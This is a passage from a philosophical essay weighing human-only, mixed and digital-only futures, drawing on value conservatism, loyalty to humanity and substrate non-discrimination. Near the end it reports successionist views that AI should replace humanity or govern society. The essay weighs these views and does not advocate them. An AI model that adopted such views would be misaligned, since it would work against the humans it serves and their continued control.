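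The bias gives a much stronger reason to keep humans if the extra weight belongs to humanity as a whole. Suppose a civilisation has 10,000 units of resources and an efficiency ratio *k* of 1,000, and humanity's survival has a fixed extra weight of 5,000.

| World | Well-being | Extra weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Mixed, 0.01% to humans | 9,999,001 | 5,000 | 10,004,001 |
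| Digital-only | 10,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 |

The mixed world now ranks first. A richer civilisation could keep the same number of humans and would give up no more to do so, so the fixed weight would not have to grow with the stakes. But that weight gives us no reason to keep more humans than humanity needs to survive. Keeping a few thousand people in a reserve might preserve the species but lose most of its languages and ways of life, so a conservative who cares about those would want to keep many more.

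If the extra weight is instead proportional to the human well-being preserved, no mixture of humans and digital minds is best. Humans should get everything if the extra weight on each unit of their well-being is above 999, and nothing if it is below 999. Bader points out that Cohen does not say how the weight depends on the value of the thing being preserved.

Humanity's long history may strengthen the case for keeping humans. In a variant of Pugh and colleagues' story, Michelangelo carves Eve without destroying *David*, then immediately thinks of a still better sculpture that would require destroying Eve. Replacing Eve seems much less objectionable than replacing *David*, and they think this is because nobody has had time to admire her. Sass argues in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical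 significance as a source of value. They could then rank a world with humans higher because of humanity's past, although a formal welfarist could not. Sass grants that our reasons to preserve historically significant things may still seem stronger than our reasons to promote them.

### Does the reason extend to future humans?

If replacement is peaceful, everyone now alive keeps their life, so a conservative objection has to be about people not yet born or about humanity itself. Cohen says that future things can have the same claim to respect as present ones. Bader takes him to mean only things that will exist whatever we choose. That reading excludes human children who will exist only if we decide against digital successors.

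Cohen's principle protects valuable things that already exist, so it gives us no reason to favour future children over the digital minds who could exist instead. But it can apply to humanity, which already exists and, like a college, needs new members to survive. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore object to the end of humanity even if it is worse for nobody, which strong person-affecting views do not allow.

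It is less clear that existing and being valuable are enough to give something this claim. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, notes that we have no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when we could have a better one. Cohen's principle can also protect the wrong thing. Nebel imagines All Souls College, one of Cohen's favourite examples, admitting undergraduates, hosting children's parties and becoming a Christian rock label. A conservative should want the old college back, but the principle favours whatever exists now, provided it has some value. Similarly, if digital minds replaced humanity and could later restore it from stored DNA, the principle would count against giving up any part of their civilisation to do so.

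Bader raises a related problem about timing. Suppose an existing thing has a value of 10, and we could replace it with something worth 14 or something worth 16. If existing adds a weight of 5, the existing thing counts for 15, so we should choose the replacement worth 16. But if we mistakenly choose the one worth 14, it gains the extra weight and counts for 19, so we have no reason to switch to the one worth 16. Likewise, replacing humanity could be wrong beforehand, but once it had happened, Cohen's principle might give nobody a reason to reverse it.

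On Samuel Scheffler's version, as Nebel explains it, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we actually value. Valuing something partly involves being attached to it, and we cannot be attached to something we have never encountered. People can therefore be attached to humanity, but not to a digital civilisation that does not yet exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so that humanity dies out with the people now alive. Nobody dies early, but he thinks many people would despair and lose confidence in the value of what they were doing. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that our reasons to want humanity to continue include love of humanity and the wish for things we value to last, as well as our own interests.

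These reasons depend on what people care about. Someone who loves mathematics or music might be content for digital minds to continue it. Someone with no attachment to humanity would have no such reason to preserve it, which Nebel thinks is a weakness of Scheffler's view. Nebel does not value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks he has some reason to prevent their destruction. Quigley also appeals to attachment, but partly because losing what we are attached to is painful. That part of the argument is about welfare, and it would not apply if the last humans were at peace with humanity's end.

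Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve something when it is worth caring about for its own sake and its preservation is good for it. This applies to people but not to pleasant sensations. He also accepts that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing, so we have no reason of this kind to create more people. If only sentient beings can fare well or badly, his principle gives us reason to preserve living humans but not to have human descendants.

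He is inclined to think that ecosystems, artworks and friendships can also fare well or badly. If so, perhaps humanity can too, and dying out might be bad for it. But he adds that some things have a proper end, and that a conversation, for example, does not benefit from continuing past that point. Someone who wants artificial successors could claim that humanity reaches its proper end once it creates them. This claim is hard to assess because humanity has no agreed purpose by which we could judge when it was finished.

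### Taking our own side

Bernard Williams defends loyalty to humans more directly in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argues that the universe has no point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. When we give humans special consideration, we are expressing a human outlook, not claiming that they matter most to the universe. He thinks we have no other outlook to start from.

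Towards the end of the essay, Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some humans might feel bound by their principles to agree. He thinks the relevant question then is "Which side are you on?"

This is close to the choice between the three worlds, with digital minds in place of the aliens. But Williams's question does not produce a ranking of worlds, because digital minds could ask it too and take their own side. An outsider with no ties to either group would have no reason of this kind to prefer a world with humans.

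It also does not settle which side a human should take. Concern for the happiness of all sentient beings is itself a human value, so a human utilitarian could say she is on their side. Williams makes a good case that loyalty to humanity need not be a mistake in reasoning, but he does much less to show that lacking this loyalty is a mistake.

Like Agar's argument, this appeal to loyalty is strongest before digital minds exist. Most of us think a parent may save her own child instead of two strangers, but fewer would agree if a thousand strangers would die. People who choose human descendants before there are any digital minds abandon no existing strangers, so loyalty to humanity can reasonably count for a great deal.

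### Is loyalty to humans like racism?

Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that what a mind runs on makes no difference to its moral status. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this "substrate non-discrimination" and adds a principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which says that how a being came into existence makes no difference either. They compare rejecting the substrate principle to racism, because they think a mind's material is no more morally important than skin colour.

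These principles rule out treating a digital mind's pain as less important than an identical human pain, but they leave room for special relationships. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that parents may have duties to their own child that they would not have to another child exactly like it. A defender of humanity can therefore accept both principles and still claim that humans have a special relationship with each other.

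She then has to say what the relationship is. If it is membership of a community, digital minds may have it too, since, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, they could belong to our communities. One might be someone's colleague or closest friend, while a human born centuries from now on a distant planet would be a stranger. Loyalty to a community would then protect its digital members as much as its human ones.

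Loyalty to a species could instead rest on shared ancestry, or on a shared pattern of birth, childhood, ageing and death. But racists also appeal to ancestry. Williams replies that racists usually support their preference with other claims, such as false ones about intelligence, whereas "he's a human being" works as a reason on its own. This reply is not very convincing, because a racist who favoured his own race without offering any such claims would be no less objectionable.

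A better reply is that racism wrongs the people it excludes. The comparison with racism would be fair if humans refused existing digital minds the computing power they needed to live merely because they were not human. Wanting there to be human children does not wrong anyone in that way. A government that encouraged births in only one race would be racist even though the children who were never born could not complain, but that is largely because its policy would insult living members of other races. A preference for human descendants insults nobody as long as no digital minds exist.

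### Could digital minds carry humanity on?

Perhaps humanity could continue, in the sense that matters, in a digital-only world. John Danaher argues in *Why We Should Create Artificial Offspring* (2018) that creating artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful. By artificial offspring he means beings that people construct, such as intelligent robots, with both human-like and other qualities. He borrows Scheffler's idea of a collective afterlife, the continuation of human-like lives after our own deaths. Danaher thinks a collective afterlife helps give our present lives meaning, and that artificial offspring could provide one, possibly better than biological descendants could.

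Whether they could depends on what we want to pass on. Some digital minds would inherit much more from us than others.

| What we might pass on | Uploads of living people | New minds brought up by humans | Minds that want only a red button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories of human life | Their own | Memories of the humans who raised them | None |
| Human projects and values | At least at first | Probably many | None |
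| Affection for particular humans | Yes | Probably | None |
| Human biology | No | No | No |

Button-pressing minds would continue nothing that people now care about, even if a simple desire theory counted their lives as extremely good. New minds brought up by humans could continue much of it, though more for some people than for others. A historian could hope that they would carry on her work, but a cancer researcher could not, since digital minds do not get cancer. Cooks, midwives and athletes would face similar problems. All this assumes that the digital minds are conscious.

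Starting with humanlike digital minds might not be enough to preserve humanity, because they could alter themselves until nothing recognisably human was left. If All Souls College became a record label and kept its name, few of its old fellows would feel that it had survived. But biological humans may also change a great deal over thousands of years, so we cannot require our successors to stay as we are. It might be more reasonable to require that each generation develops from the one before and can decide what to keep.

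Cohen describes a man who gradually replaces his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls this "surely a ghastly scenario". He also says that he would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues question whether the man's situation is ghastly. If he is glad of the result, it is hard to see what he has lost, although someone who values human bodies for their own sake will disagree.

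The more our successors have to inherit from us, the less efficiently they are likely to turn resources into well-being. Suppose that digital successors with human memories, friendships and projects produce 120 units of well-being per unit of resources (*k* = 120), while minds designed only for well-being produce 1,000 (*k* = 1,000). With 100 units of resources, the successors would have 12,000 units of well-being and the optimised minds 100,000. The total view then favours replacing the successors, just as it favoured replacing humans. Anyone who welcomes digital minds because they would continue humanity therefore has a reason to oppose the digital-only world that the total view ranks highest.

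Danaher's argument also gives us no reason to stop having human children, since biological and artificial descendants could both belong to a collective afterlife. The argument weakens the claim that a digital-only future must break the connection with us, but does not show that such a future would be better than a mixed one.

### The public dispute about successors

Some people in the AI industry now say openly that machines should succeed us, and critics call them "successionists". In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.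 Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

Faggella's case does not seem to rest mainly on welfare. His podcast, The Trajectory, is about what the "trajectory of intelligence beyond humanity" should be. One of its guests, the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, starts from the claim that humanity is not the centre of value.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, has a similar view. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says our understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness "can go on without meat humans". An essay by David A. Price in the Wall Street Journal, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quotes him comparing AIs to children and saying he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". The comparison resembles Danaher's idea, but it is imperfect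 because most parents do not expect their children to wipe them out.

Others appeal to historical or economic forces. According to Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), the philosopher Nick Land sees capitalism as uniquely suited to bringing about human extinction and an artificial superintelligence. Even if he were right about where capitalism leads, that would not show the result was good.

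These arguments can conflict with the argument from welfare. Suppose a machine made brilliant discoveries but felt nothing. Someone who values intelligence for its own sake might want such machines to replace us, but on a welfare-based view a world containing only them would be worth nothing. Now suppose we could create simple minds that were blissfully happy but discovered nothing. The total view would rank a world full of them very highly, but that world would not satisfy someone who wanted intelligence to grow. Evidence that AI will surpass us intellectually therefore does little to support Shiller's argument, which depends on artificial minds having better lives than ours.

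Opponents of succession also have different reasons. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, told Jacobin that people like Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought this should be a crime. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, calls for a new humanism, and in a podcast for Vox she connects successionism with old religious ideas about salvation. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist ideas spread because they make the dangers of AI less painful to think about. That might explain their appeal, but it is not evidence that they are false.

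Leaders of AI companies generally do not endorse replacement in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that his company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with a 2017 blog post in which he said that humans could either fade away as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or find a way to merge with it. If humans merged with it, some people now alive might become digital themselves.

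A separate dispute is whether humans should hand control to AI while continuing to exist. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people she has met in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Meta's Alexandr Wang rejects any such "handover" of society, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A world that AI governed for the benefit of humans would still be a mixed world, so someone could strongly object to AI rule and still prefer that world to a digital-only one.
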